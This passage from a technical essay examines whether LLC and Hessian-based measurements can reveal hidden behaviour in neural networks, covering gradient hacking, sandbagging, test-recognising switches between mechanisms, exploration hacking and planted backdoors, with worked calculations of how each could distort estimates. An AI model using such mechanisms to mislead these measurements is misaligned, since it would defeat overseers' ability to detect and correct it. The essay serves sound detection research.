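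A ridge of this kind would be a property of nearby weights, which loss-landscape measurements are sensitive to. But whether a model could create one is controversial. Gao, in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, points out that the loss on a fixed dataset is a fixed function of the weights. A model's weights are a point on the landscape, so they can't change its shape. The landscape for the other weights does depend on the weights of the scheming part if these are held constant, but training changes them too. Gao concludes that a gradient hacker would need a minimum that also serves its goal, an obstacle that stops training from reaching a minimum, or influence over its future training data. Ngo (2022), in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, accepts that the landscape is fixed but says that a model in a sense "chooses" it, since the landscape depends on how the model reasons.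 He adds that the weights behind a high-level decision might be robust enough to change more slowly than the weights they influence.

The case against gradient hacking is strongest for mechanisms that raise the training loss. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that gradient descent would dismantle such a mechanism by adjusting its internal weights, its inputs, its outputs and whatever it acts on, all at once and each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A sharp rise in loss a short distance away in weight space wouldn't protect the mechanism, because the gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. Training would step into the high-loss region and then bring the loss back down. A random walk of finite size can also reach that region, so the sharp rise could increase an LLC estimate even if it has no effect on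 training.

Conjecture also lists loopholes, including regions where the landscape's curvature makes gradient descent very slow. It suggests inspecting the Hessian to find regions of high curvature, which works only if the data used to compute the Hessian activate the mechanism.

Attempts to build something similar provide a little evidence. One commenter on Hubinger's post trained a digit classifier to read 3s as 8s while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero, hoping that further training would leave the error in place. Further training corrected it, though the commenter hadn't tried very hard. *Can Models Gradient Hack SFT Elicitation?* draws on a larger body of work on tamper resistance, in which developers optimise the weights directly so that later training won't remove safety properties. A few hundred steps of further training consistently undo the protection provided by one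 prominent method. A developer has every option that a model has and more, so the post concludes that resisting supervised training should be hard for a model of roughly human ability.

That conclusion applies only partly to measurements. A tamper-resistant model has to withstand hundreds of steps of training aimed at changing it. To distort an LLC estimate, an effect only has to last for a random walk that a spring-like force keeps close to its starting point, such as the 200-step walks that Hoogland and colleagues used. The effect could also arise without any scheming by the model, either because someone trained it in deliberately or as a side effect of ordinary training.

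In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own outputs, so it can influence its training data. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to resist reinforcement learning by avoiding high-scoring answers. *Did Claude 3 Opus Align Itself via Gradient Hacking?* (2026) discusses speculation that the Anthropic model similarly influenced its training to reinforce its own good values.

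### Greater confidence

Recognising the data could most easily affect a measurement by making the model more confident, which training encourages. The formula for the Hessian includes $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives its answer. This is 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. If a network is this much more confident on familiar inputs, the measured curvature can be up to 90 times lower even though its internal structure is the same. Language models choose among many tokens, but their curvature in the logits also vanishes as the probability of one token approaches 1.

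How much the curvature falls depends on where the extra confidence comes from. Adding a constant to the logit doesn't change its derivatives, so the curvature falls by the full factor of 90. Multiplying the logit by a constant makes it more sensitive to the weights, which offsets part of the fall. Raising the confidence from 0.9 to 0.999 this way requires multiplying the logit by 3.14, which increases its squared gradient 9.9-fold, so the curvature falls only about 9-fold.

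The table covers a single weight whose gradient $\nabla z$ equals 1 at $p = 0.9$. It uses the settings of the two-block example ($n\beta = 1000$, $\gamma = 10$) and assumes the slopes from different examples cancel, as they do at a minimum.

| Probability of the favoured answer | Curvature, constant added | Adds to LLC estimate | Curvature, logit multiplied | Adds to LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
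| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.45 | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.043 | 0.41 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

The weight contributes 1/2 to the exact LLC in every row, because the loss remains quadratic. Confidence therefore distorts the Hessian and the practical estimate, but leaves the exact LLC unchanged as long as the probabilities stay below 1.

All of this can happen in a model without goals. Confidence in correct answers lowers the loss, so gradient descent produces it on any data the network sees often, and the sceptics' arguments about gradient hacking don't apply. Ordinary memorisation also shrinks $p(1-p)$, but it doesn't always lower the total curvature. Merullo and colleagues built on findings that the loss on a memorised passage is sharply curved, which is possible if recitation depends heavily on a few directions in the weights and $\nabla z$ is large along them.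 A small $p(1-p)$ lowers the curvature while a large $\nabla z$ raises it, and theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

The effect of confidence can even reverse when the disturbance is large. If SGLD disturbs a network so much that it can only guess, the loss ends at the same high level wherever it began, so a network that started with a lower loss shows a larger rise. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a 2026 paper, reports a pattern close to this. Across 154 training checkpoints, the response to SGLD had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the undisturbed loss, although it did not exactly match the prediction for uniform guessing. Such an overall response adds little to what the loss already shows. Measurements on individual components of the network were more informative, because they still had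 a median association of 0.605 with a separate distance measure after the researchers controlled for training time and loss.

Estimates can still be informative when the loss is low. When Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum, the training loss reached zero in most runs, but the LLC estimates still differed in a consistent order. Their settings help explain this. With $\gamma = 1$ and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $n\beta$ is about 4,600 at the theoretical $\beta$, so a direction with a curvature of only 0.0002 contributes half its full value. The estimates can therefore include directions that confidence has flattened considerably. Confidence may still account for some of the differences between runs, since two losses that both look like zero on a graph can differ by a factor of ten.

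A distortion due to confidence is easy to detect because the loss is lower on the estimation data than on new data of the same kind and difficulty. Researchers can check for it by reporting both losses alongside the curvature, or by rescaling the logits so that average confidence is the same on both datasets before comparing curvature.

### Deliberately worse answers

A model that recognises a test might instead answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This raises $L_n(w^*)$, which the estimator subtracts, so the LLC estimate falls. But the LLC's definition assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum of the loss. If the network could easily do better on the estimation data, there are probably weights nearby with a lower loss, and SGLD drifts towards them.

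Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the trained network's loss exceeds the lowest loss within reach. If the walk settles around the better weights, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat\lambda \approx \hat\lambda_{\text{better}} - n\beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\hat\lambda_{\text{better}}$ is the estimate that a walk starting from the better weights would give. With $n\beta = 1000$, an excess loss of 0.05 lowers the estimate by 50, which is enough to cancel all 100 weights of block A in the two-block example. A larger excess makes the estimate negative.

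A negative estimate is a warning sign because the true LLC can't be negative: the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within a tolerance can't grow as the tolerance shrinks. The estimate turns negative when copies of the trained network, altered by random noise and a little training on the data, do better on average than the network itself. Experiments that add only noise to the weights test for a similar improvement.

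A negative LLC estimate can have many innocent explanations. Training may have stopped early, or the estimation data may come from a distribution the network never learned, which is common for a data-refined LLC. Lau and colleagues warn that a walk can move into a region of lower loss even when it starts from a true local minimum. A negative estimate is more suspicious when the network does well on closely matched questions and badly only on the test questions.

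*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) shows how these measurements can go wrong without a model exploiting them. It studies a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two hidden units and then reconstructs them. The network's loss landscape has many known points where the slope is zero, some with high loss. Walks from the high-loss points sometimes dropped suddenly to a different solution with lower loss, and the estimates there came out negative. For their final estimates, Chen and colleagues ran ten walks from each point and discarded any walk in which more than 5% of the samples had a loss below the starting value. They also adjusted the step size by hand, over a hundredfold range, until most walks passed. For three points with exact coefficients of 7, 8.5 and 8.5, the remaining walks gave 7.7, 9.9 and 9.0.

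Discarding these walks made sense because the researchers already knew which solution they wanted to measure. In a test for hidden behaviour, the discarded walks could be the most important result. Other standard remedies have the same drawback. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter walks or a stronger pull towards the trained weights. They also removed negative and divergent cases by hand from their image-classifier experiments. Hoogland and colleagues list escape to a better optimum as a common failure of SGLD when the pull is too weak, and recommend plotting the running estimate to detect it. Anyone using these remedies in a safety test should report how many walks they discarded and the estimates before any adjustment.

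A strong pull can hide almost all of the drift. With the settings Chen and Murfet report for Pythia-6.9B ($n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 300$) and a curvature of 1, the average position moves only 3% of the way to the better weights, which recovers about 6% of the excess loss.

The 5% rule can also miss a moderate distortion. In the two-block example without rare inputs, the rise in loss along the walk, multiplied by $n\beta$, averages about 50, with a standard deviation of 7. An excess loss of 0.01 would lower the estimate to about 40, but almost no samples would fall below the starting loss. The excess would have to reach about 0.04 for 5% of samples to do so. A more sensitive check is to run a few steps of gradient descent without noise on the estimation data. If the loss soon falls below its starting value, the network was not at a minimum on that data.

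Training on the inputs where a model sandbags works against the sandbagging, for the reasons Conjecture gives. Worse answers raise the loss, so gradient descent removes whatever causes them. The behaviour is more likely to survive on inputs that training never included, or where training rewarded something other than correct answers.

### A switch between two mechanisms

The network might also give its normal answers but compute them differently. Suppose it has one mechanism for data it recognises as a test, another for all other data, and a switch that chooses between them. A measurement on recognised data then describes the first mechanism and leaves out the second, just as it leaves out block B.

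Whether the switch itself affects the measurement depends on whether the two mechanisms give the same outputs on the estimation data. If they do, moving the switch doesn't change the loss, so the weights that control only the switch look flat, and training on this data creates no pressure to remove them. If the outputs differ, disturbing the switch sends some inputs to the wrong mechanism and raises the loss. The measurement can then detect the switch, but a firmly set switch may still show very little curvature.

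To see why, let $u$ be the input to the switch, and let the share of the output that comes from the wrong mechanism be $1/(1+e^{u})$. The trained network has $u = 10$, so this share is only 0.000045. Complete misrouting would add 5 to the loss, and partial misrouting adds a proportional amount:

$$\ell(u) = \frac{5}{1+e^{u}}.$$

Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4 to $u$. This is less extreme than it sounds. If $u$ is a sum over 1,600 inputs of size 1, independent noise of 0.1 on each weight is enough. Lau and colleagues note that the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise is approximately half the variance times the trace of the Hessian. Here the second derivative is about 0.00023, and the approximation gives

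$$\tfrac12 \times 16 \times 0.00023 \approx 0.002.$$

The true mean is about 0.06, roughly 30 times as large. Most draws barely raise the loss, but about one in 160 pushes $u$ below zero, where the wrong mechanism supplies more than half of the output. The curvature at $u = 10$ does not reflect these rare failures, because the sigmoid is nearly flat there. A possible sign of such a mechanism is therefore a mean rise in loss far above both the median rise and the value that the curvature predicts. An ordinary fragile mechanism could produce the same pattern, so finding it would show that a threshold is nearby but not what the threshold is for.

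SGLD can give a different result from plain noise because it penalises moves that raise the loss. Suppose that the pull towards the trained weights alone would give $u$ the same standard deviation of 4. With $n\beta = 1000$, complete misrouting lowers the probability of a setting by a factor of about $e^{5000}$, so the walk practically never goes there. Numerical integration over the localised posterior shows that the switch contributes about −0.07 to the LLC estimate. The contribution is slightly negative because the walk spends more time at values of $u$ that set the switch even more firmly. Multiplying the mean rise under plain noise by the same $n\beta$ would give 57. At $n\beta = 10$, the corresponding figures are about 0.04 and 0.6. An LLC estimate can therefore miss a switch that plain noise of the same size would reveal, even when the two mechanisms give different answers.

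A real switch would probably be easier to detect than this one. Its input would depend on the weights that recognise the data, and disturbing those weights would often disturb other computations too. SGLD in practice also takes finite steps on small batches, so it can overshoot to weights that have almost no probability under the exact posterior. But a network could recognise the data in several redundant ways, so that no small change to the weights disables all of them.

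Cryptography limits what any search for traces can find. According to *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an adversary can plant undetectable backdoors in sufficiently expressive models. The result assumes that a malicious party controls the training and that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computation, so it concerns what a skilled attacker could plant, not what a model is likely to develop in ordinary training.

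## Experiments on ordinary networks: changing the data and the settings

A distorted LLC estimate is harder to notice if estimates already vary a lot in ordinary networks. They change when researchers use different data, choose different SGLD settings, or simply repeat the random walk. Several experiments show how large these changes are.

### One language model on different kinds of text

The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues followed through training has 16 attention heads in two layers. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated a separate LLC for each head by letting SGLD change only that head's weights and keeping all the others at their trained values. They then repeated the measurement with computer code from GitHub instead of the training text to get a data-refined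 LLC for each head.

They interpret a head's LLC as how much information its weights hold about the patterns in the data. This follows from the definition. Halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume of acceptable weights by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying weights that meet the stricter standard takes about $\lambda$ more bits.

Wang and colleagues predicted that using code as the data would lower the LLCs of multigram heads and raise those of induction heads. Multigram heads mostly memorise common combinations of a few tokens, and many combinations that are common in prose are rare in code. Induction heads help to predict repeated variable names and syntax, which are common in code. Both predictions were correct for the heads in the second layer.

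At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on the training text, but on code one head's LLC was much higher than the other's. Wang and colleagues tested this difference by ablation, disabling a head and looking for the predictions that got worse. The head with the higher LLC on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Ablation doesn't use the LLC, so this is good evidence that the two heads do different things. The training text presumably included code or something like it, and averaging over all the text hid the difference.

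Wang and colleagues also generated estimation data with a simpler, one-layer language model, which can predict simple multigrams but little else. The LLCs on this data resembled the ordinary ones early in training and began to diverge in the third stage, around the time that previous-token heads form. The heads were apparently losing some of their information about simple multigrams. Surprisingly, these LLCs fell substantially even in first-layer heads that still mattered for predicting multigrams. This helped Wang and colleagues find a mechanism in which heads in both layers work together to predict more complex combinations.

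Comparing heads on the same text, or one head over time, is safer than comparing a single head's value on prose with its value on code, because the trained weights may be further from a minimum on one kind of text than on the other. Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimates are accurate, but they have some reason to trust how the estimates rank the heads.

### Predicting the effect of a small change in the data

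Researchers can also predict how a network will respond to a change in the data before they make it. Suppose they give a small extra share $h$ of the dataset to one example with loss $\ell(w)$. The total loss becomes $(1-h)L(w) + h\,\ell(w)$, and SGLD visits slightly different weights. For any quantity $\phi(w)$, the susceptibility is the rate at which its average over the localised posterior changes as $h$ increases from zero, divided by $n\beta$:

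$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\,\mathbb{E}_h[\phi]\,\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\ \ell(w) - L(w)\big].$$

The quantity $\phi$ is usually the rise in the overall loss when only one component's weights move, so each example has one susceptibility per component. Computing the covariance requires the example's loss trace, the sequence of its losses along the walk, but the example need not be in the estimation data. One set of walks can therefore predict the response to many possible changes in the dataset.

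In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, using a language model with 14 million weights. They found 510 clusters of tokens to which the attention heads responded similarly. One contained words that open a sentence, and another contained exponents in mathematical expressions. About half the clusters matched features found by a quite different method, sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into simpler parts.

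*Patterning* tested whether susceptibilities can predict changes in the LLC. Its networks classify sequences of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but the wrong order, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the data perfectly with either of two rules. Nested networks check the order, while Equal-Count networks only compare the numbers. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it uses.

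The researchers measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training examples and compared the three networks closest to each rule. They then built two new datasets:

- **Almost Nested** contains many sequences that would be correct without an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end. The researchers replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 original examples with such sequences, and expected the LLC of Nested networks to rise.
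- **Almost Equal** contains many sequences with two parentheses too many of one kind. The researchers removed 67,100 original examples to make room for them, and expected the LLC of Equal-Count networks to rise.

They estimated the LLCs of 15 trained networks on the original data and on both new datasets. On Almost Nested, the LLC rose substantially for Nested networks and hardly changed for Equal-Count networks, as predicted. On Almost Equal, it fell for all the networks, but most for Nested networks.

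The explanation in *Patterning* is that the change in the data may have been too large for a linear prediction. Susceptibilities also leave out part of the effect. When researchers estimate an LLC on a new dataset, the walk visits different weights, but the new data also determine the loss at each of them. For a small change, the two effects together are

$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh} = n\beta\Big[\,n\beta\,\chi + \mathbb{E}_w\big[\ell(w) - L(w)\big] - \big(\ell(w^*) - L(w^*)\big)\Big],$$

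and the susceptibility $\chi$ covers only the first term. Consider a single quadratic weight with curvature 1, and add a little of an example with curvature 2. With the settings of the two-block example ($n\beta = 1000$, $\gamma = 10$), the first term contributes −0.490 and the others +0.495. The estimate rises slightly although the susceptibility is negative. A bracket classifier is much more complicated than one quadratic weight, and the result on Almost Nested shows that the prediction can have the right sign. But a susceptibility alone does not determine which way the LLC will move.

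The researchers also tested the LLC results by retraining. If training favours solutions with a lower LLC, both new datasets should change which rule networks learn. The researchers trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the omitted sequences, where a perfect Nested network scores 1 and a perfect Equal-Count network scores 0. The average score was 0.310 after training on the original data, 0.004 on Almost Nested and 0.497 on Almost Equal. Both shifts match the measured LLCs, including the unexpected result that Nested networks became simpler relative to Equal-Count networks on Almost Equal.

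Every example in all three datasets has the same correct answer under both rules, yet the LLCs of the two kinds of network responded differently. This is encouraging for anyone worried about omission, because it suggests that changing the data can help distinguish two mechanisms even if the data include no input on which their answers differ. However, the researchers could choose the examples only because they already had networks that used each rule. The networks also used these rules on ordinary inputs, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

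### When the network generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, a network's weights determine its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its actions affect the data it encounters next. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended singular learning theory to this setting. It replaces the loss with the regret $G(w)$, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy with weights $w$.

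To calculate the regret, one needs trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that make up whole episodes. An LLC estimate compares the regret of many slightly different policies, but trajectories from one policy don't directly show how another would do. Importance weighting corrects for this. If a policy with weights $w_i$ produced trajectory $\tau_i$, the estimated regret of the policy with weights $w$ is

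$$\hat G(w) = \frac{r_1 g_1 + r_2 g_2 + \dots + r_n g_n}{n}, \qquad r_i = \frac{P(\tau_i \mid w)}{P(\tau_i \mid w_i)}.$$

Here $P(\tau_i \mid w)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the policy with weights $w$, and $g_i$ is how far the trajectory's reward falls short of the best expected reward from the same starting point. A trajectory that the new policy would produce three times as often as the old one counts three times as much. We need only the two policies' action probabilities to calculate the ratio, because the terms that depend on the environment cancel.

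The estimator is correct on average only if the sampling policy can produce every trajectory that the new policy can. Weighting can't recover the outcome of a trajectory that the sampling policy never produces. Most policy networks give every action at least a tiny probability, which formally satisfies the requirement but may not help in practice. Suppose an agent follows a harmful trajectory once in a million episodes, while a perturbed copy follows it half the time. The correct weight for that trajectory is 500,000, but a sample of 4,800 episodes has less than a 0.5% chance of including it. This is another case of omission, but here the agent's own behaviour determines what the sample leaves out.

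Elliott and colleagues avoid most of this problem because each perturbed copy generates its own trajectories. If a copy starts opening the door, its trajectories include the consequences. The researchers chose this method because it usually gives less noisy estimates. They still choose the levels, which are the situations the agent starts in.

Elliott and colleagues trained agents to control a mouse looking for cheese in an empty grid of 11 by 11 squares. During training, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest. (The caption to their first figure gives about a third, but the mixing parameter of 0.6 implies 40%.) Training typically went through three stages, and they estimated the LLC in each stage for 25 independently trained agents.

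| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | As a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 | 20% |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 | 37% |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 26% |

The LLC increased as the regret fell, but a statistical test on 23 runs that had all three stages rejected a linear relation between the two ($p \approx 0.0001$). In every run, the LLC also declined gradually during the third stage while the policy barely changed, so a change in the LLC doesn't always reflect a comparable change in behaviour.

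Elliott and colleagues also estimated LLCs using only levels with the cheese in the corner. On these levels, a mouse that heads for the corner does as well as one that looks for the cheese, so regret can't distinguish the second stage from the third. The LLC curve still often spiked or changed slope suddenly at the transition. A likely reason is that an agent that has learned to find the cheese uses the same mechanism even when the cheese is in the corner.

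The estimates varied much more on corner levels than on the training mixture, both within and between runs. Elliott and colleagues give no figures for this comparison and suggest that better settings might reduce the variation. They argue that comparing LLCs across level distributions makes sense because changing the proportions of corner and random levels doesn't change which policies are optimal. But this holds only when both kinds of level are present, because heading for the corner is also optimal on corner levels alone. The visible sign was also a change during training, and a researcher with only the finished agent would have had no earlier values to compare it with.

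### Tests with known answers

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) compared SGLD with four related sampling methods on randomly generated deep linear networks of up to about 100 million weights, for which they could calculate the exact LLC.

Every method gave the right answer on average at some step size. With plain SGLD, however, a significant fraction of the walks diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero. Two methods that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked pairs of networks correctly. When the steps were too large, the method based on the training algorithm RMSProp produced values far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights, while the one based on Adam gradually became inaccurate without an obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version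 because researchers who don't know the right answer can still tell when it has failed.

A quadratic loss shows why the step size matters so much. Cai calculates the exact bias for this case. In the notation of the SGLD step given earlier, and ignoring the pull towards the trained weights, a direction with curvature $\kappa$ contributes

$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{1}{1 - \eta\, n\beta\,\kappa/4}$$

instead of 1/2. The estimate is too high for any positive step size $\eta$, and the walk diverges once $\eta\, n\beta\,\kappa$ reaches 4. A step size that works on one dataset can therefore fail on another that makes the loss steeper. A researcher who adds unusual inputs should check the step size again before attributing a jump in the LLC to the network.

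Even a perfect sampler would not give the exact LLC at practical settings. For the loss $w_1^2w_2^2$, the exact LLC is 1/2, but Cai calculates that a perfect sampler with $n\beta = 10{,}000$ and a weak pull would give 0.43, about 14% too low. The error shrinks with the logarithm of $n\beta$, so halving it would require an $n\beta$ roughly 1.4 million times larger. Real networks probably have many directions that interact this way, and no one knows how large the resulting error is in a language model.

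The tests on deep linear networks, like the earlier tests by Lau and colleagues, take their answers from the network itself, so they don't show how changing the data would affect the estimates.

### Settings, baselines and noise

Researchers use very different settings for $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. In the quadratic formula, a direction contributes half its full value when its curvature equals $\gamma/(n\beta)$, so this ratio is a rough guide to how shallow a direction can be and still count in an estimate.

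| Networks | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Curvature that counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Small language model (*Patterning*) | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Bracket classifiers (*Patterning*) | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Gridworld agents (Elliott and colleagues) | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 classifiers (Lau and colleagues) | about 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The ratio varies by a factor of more than 100,000. This comparison is rough because the losses have different scales and the gridworld estimates use adaptive steps. Still, LLC values from different papers are not directly comparable.

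The settings also help explain why Chen and Murfet's estimates for Pythia models are only in the hundreds, although the largest models have billions of weights. If every curvature is well below 30, a direction with curvature $\kappa$ contributes about $\kappa/60$, so the whole estimate is about one-sixtieth of the Hessian's trace, and doubling $\beta$ roughly doubles it. An estimate of 300 would then mean that the trace is about 18,000, not that the model uses about 600 weights.

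The choice of baseline can matter even more. Cai trained five small classifiers on handwritten digits and ran five walks from each at many points in training. The table gives the averages for five ways of estimating the LLC from the losses on these walks. The first three subtract different baselines from the average loss, and the last two use the variance of the loss, which requires no baseline. In theory, $(n\beta)^2$ times this variance also approaches the LLC for a suitable minimum and a large $n\beta$.

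| Epoch | Baseline: trained network's loss | Baseline: lowest loss on the walk | Baseline: lowest loss on the final walk | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate in the first column rises by 121. The estimates that use the other two baselines fall by 26 and 412, even though all three come from the same networks and walks. Cai doesn't treat any of these values as a true LLC, because a network in the middle of training usually isn't at a minimum. The large negative value at epoch 1 shows how strongly the slope of the loss can affect the standard estimate.

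The last two columns differ because each loss is measured on a small random batch, so it would vary even if the weights stayed still. The uncorrected variance includes this noise. Cai measured the noise by evaluating the same weights on several fresh batches, and then subtracted it. At epoch 40, the noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. In all five networks, the uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 while the corrected variance rose.

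The strength of the pull towards the trained weights also affected the trend. Across the four strengths Cai tested, the average change in the uncorrected variance between epochs 40 and 100 ranged from −346 to +76, whereas the corrected variance rose at every strength, by between 6 and 101.

An informal test posted on a forum in May 2026 used a toy network that compresses sparse features into two dimensions. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, only about a quarter made the sudden transition that researchers usually describe. In a version with less sparse data, where no transition happens, the LLC drifted about three times as much during training as in the standard version. The post gives no error range for this ratio, and changing the sparsity changes both the training task and the scale of the loss. Still, like the gradual decline in the gridworld, the result suggests that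 a change in the LLC isn't enough to show that a new mechanism has formed.

### How large a distortion would have to be

The spread between ordinary networks gives a rough threshold for noticing a distortion. Suppose a researcher flags a network if its value is at least two standard deviations from the mean of networks trained the same way. For Cai's classifiers at epoch 100, the standard estimate had a mean of 373 and a standard deviation of 6.3, so a shift of about 3% would stand out. For gridworld agents, the shift would have to be about 75% in the second stage and 52% in the third.

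Omitting block B from the two-block example lowers the exact LLC from 60 to 50 (17%). A drop of that size would be easy to see given the spread in Cai's classifiers, but not given the spread in the gridworld. Chen and Murfet's theorem gave a bound of 0.04 for a behaviour on one input in 10,000, under assumptions that may not hold in practice. A change that small in an estimate in the hundreds would be impossible to notice in any of these experiments.

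Deliberately poor answers would have to be very poor to shift the LLC estimate much. At the gridworld settings, an excess regret of $\Delta$ lowers the estimate by roughly $1000\Delta$, so a shift of two standard deviations in the third stage requires an excess regret of about 0.17, where the maximum reward in an episode is 1. Anyone who looked at the agent's score would probably notice the problem before estimating an LLC.

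Measuring the same network on two datasets is more sensitive, because differences between networks no longer affect the comparison. Researchers can reduce sampling noise by running more walks and by using the same random noise on both datasets, as Hoogland and colleagues did for different checkpoints. But the two datasets may give different values even without distortion. For example, Almost Equal lowered the LLC of bracket classifiers that had no reason to treat it as a test. A difference between a famous benchmark and a set of new questions is therefore evidence of distortion only if it is larger than the difference for comparable networks that never saw the benchmark.

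## Experiments on networks with planted hidden behaviour

Backdoored networks allow researchers to take a measurement on clean inputs, repeat it on triggered ones, and see what the first measurement missed.

### Curvature on clean and triggered images

In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for the Hessian, using 18-layer image classifiers with backdoors from a range of known attacks. Each attack had altered 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They calculated the largest eigenvalue and the trace of each network's Hessian from 1,024 images, separately for clean and triggered images.

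On clean images, most of the backdoored networks were at fairly flat points of the landscape. On triggered images, the sharpness depended on the attack. For three attacks that add the same kind of pattern to every image, the landscape was even flatter than on clean images. For attacks whose pattern varies from image to image, it could be very sharp. It was also very sharp for BadNets, even though BadNets puts the same small patch on every image. Adding triggered images to the estimation data therefore may not raise the measured curvature.

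WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, left the landscape sharp on clean images too, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.2. Wu and colleagues infer that a backdoor can also affect how a network learns clean images. The number alone is weak evidence for this, since Chen and Murfet cite a largest eigenvalue of about 150 for an ordinary image classifier. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) reports a largest eigenvalue of 35.7 on clean data and 10.4 (standard deviation 15.9) on triggered data for one poisoned classifier of house numbers.

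Some researchers expect backdoors in general to leave traces on clean data. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) conjectures that a backdoored network reaches a sharper minimum than a benign one, even on clean data, because it has to learn two data distributions. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) supports a similar claim with a theorem about training data that include the poisoned examples. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change, and a higher limit doesn't prove that the curvature is higher. In logistic regression, a much simpler model, *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) found that poisoning raised the norm of the Hessian only slightly. Researchers may therefore be able to detect some backdoors from their side effects on clean data, but these effects vary too much in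 size to be reliable.

Wu and colleagues also argue that after a backdoor defence has repaired a network, it "makes no sense" to use the Hessian to measure sharpness on triggered images with the attacker's labels. The repaired network no longer gives those images the attacker's label, so its weights are not at a local minimum of the loss for those images and labels. Using the network's own predictions as labels avoids most of this problem and doesn't require knowing what the backdoor does.

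### A separate value for each input

The LLC estimate is an average, so it can be split into one value per input:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\lambda_i, \qquad \hat\lambda_i = n\beta\Big[\mathbb{E}_w[\ell_i(w)] - \ell_i(w^*)\Big].$$

The per-input LLC $\hat\lambda_i$ measures how much the loss on one input rises as SGLD moves through nearby weights. It can be calculated for any input, including inputs outside the estimation data.

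In the two-block example, with no rare inputs in the estimation data, the overall estimate and the value for each ordinary input are both 49.5. But the weights of block B drift freely, so if the researcher records the loss on a rare input during the same walk, its per-input value is 1,000. The loss on a rare input therefore rises about 20 times as much as the loss on an ordinary one, although the overall estimate leaves out block B.

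*Interpreting Complexity*, a blog post on per-input LLCs, tests the idea on a small classifier trained on handwritten digits, 10% of which were mislabelled. The classifier reached near-perfect accuracy on both the mislabelled digits and an ordinary test set, so it must have memorised the wrong labels. The mislabelled digits had significantly higher per-input LLCs than the others. Their loss traces also formed a separate cluster, and a linear model identified mislabelled digits from the traces with over 95% accuracy.

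The post's explanation is that SGLD readily damages weights that serve one memorised digit, because doing so raises the average loss only by order $1/n$. In a classifier trained only on correct labels, digits with a high per-input LLC were mostly misshapen or ambiguous, and those with a low one were simple and typical. The initial loss did not predict it, so the measurement wasn't merely picking out digits that were difficult for the classifier.

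Some patterns in the traces don't come from anything the network has learned. Digits with the same label clustered tightly even before training, probably because the random changes to the weights raise or lower the score for a whole label at once, so the losses of all digits with that label move together.

The post also reports a small test on a language model, in which the experimenter fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model on simple children's stories and added a few unusual phrases with odd continuations. These continuations include a long string of binary digits and a word repeated ten times. In the examples shown, the four planted sequences have per-input LLCs between 270 and 364, and the seven ordinary ones between 170 and 217. The post acknowledges that other methods, such as gradients on individual inputs, could also detect such obvious anomalies.

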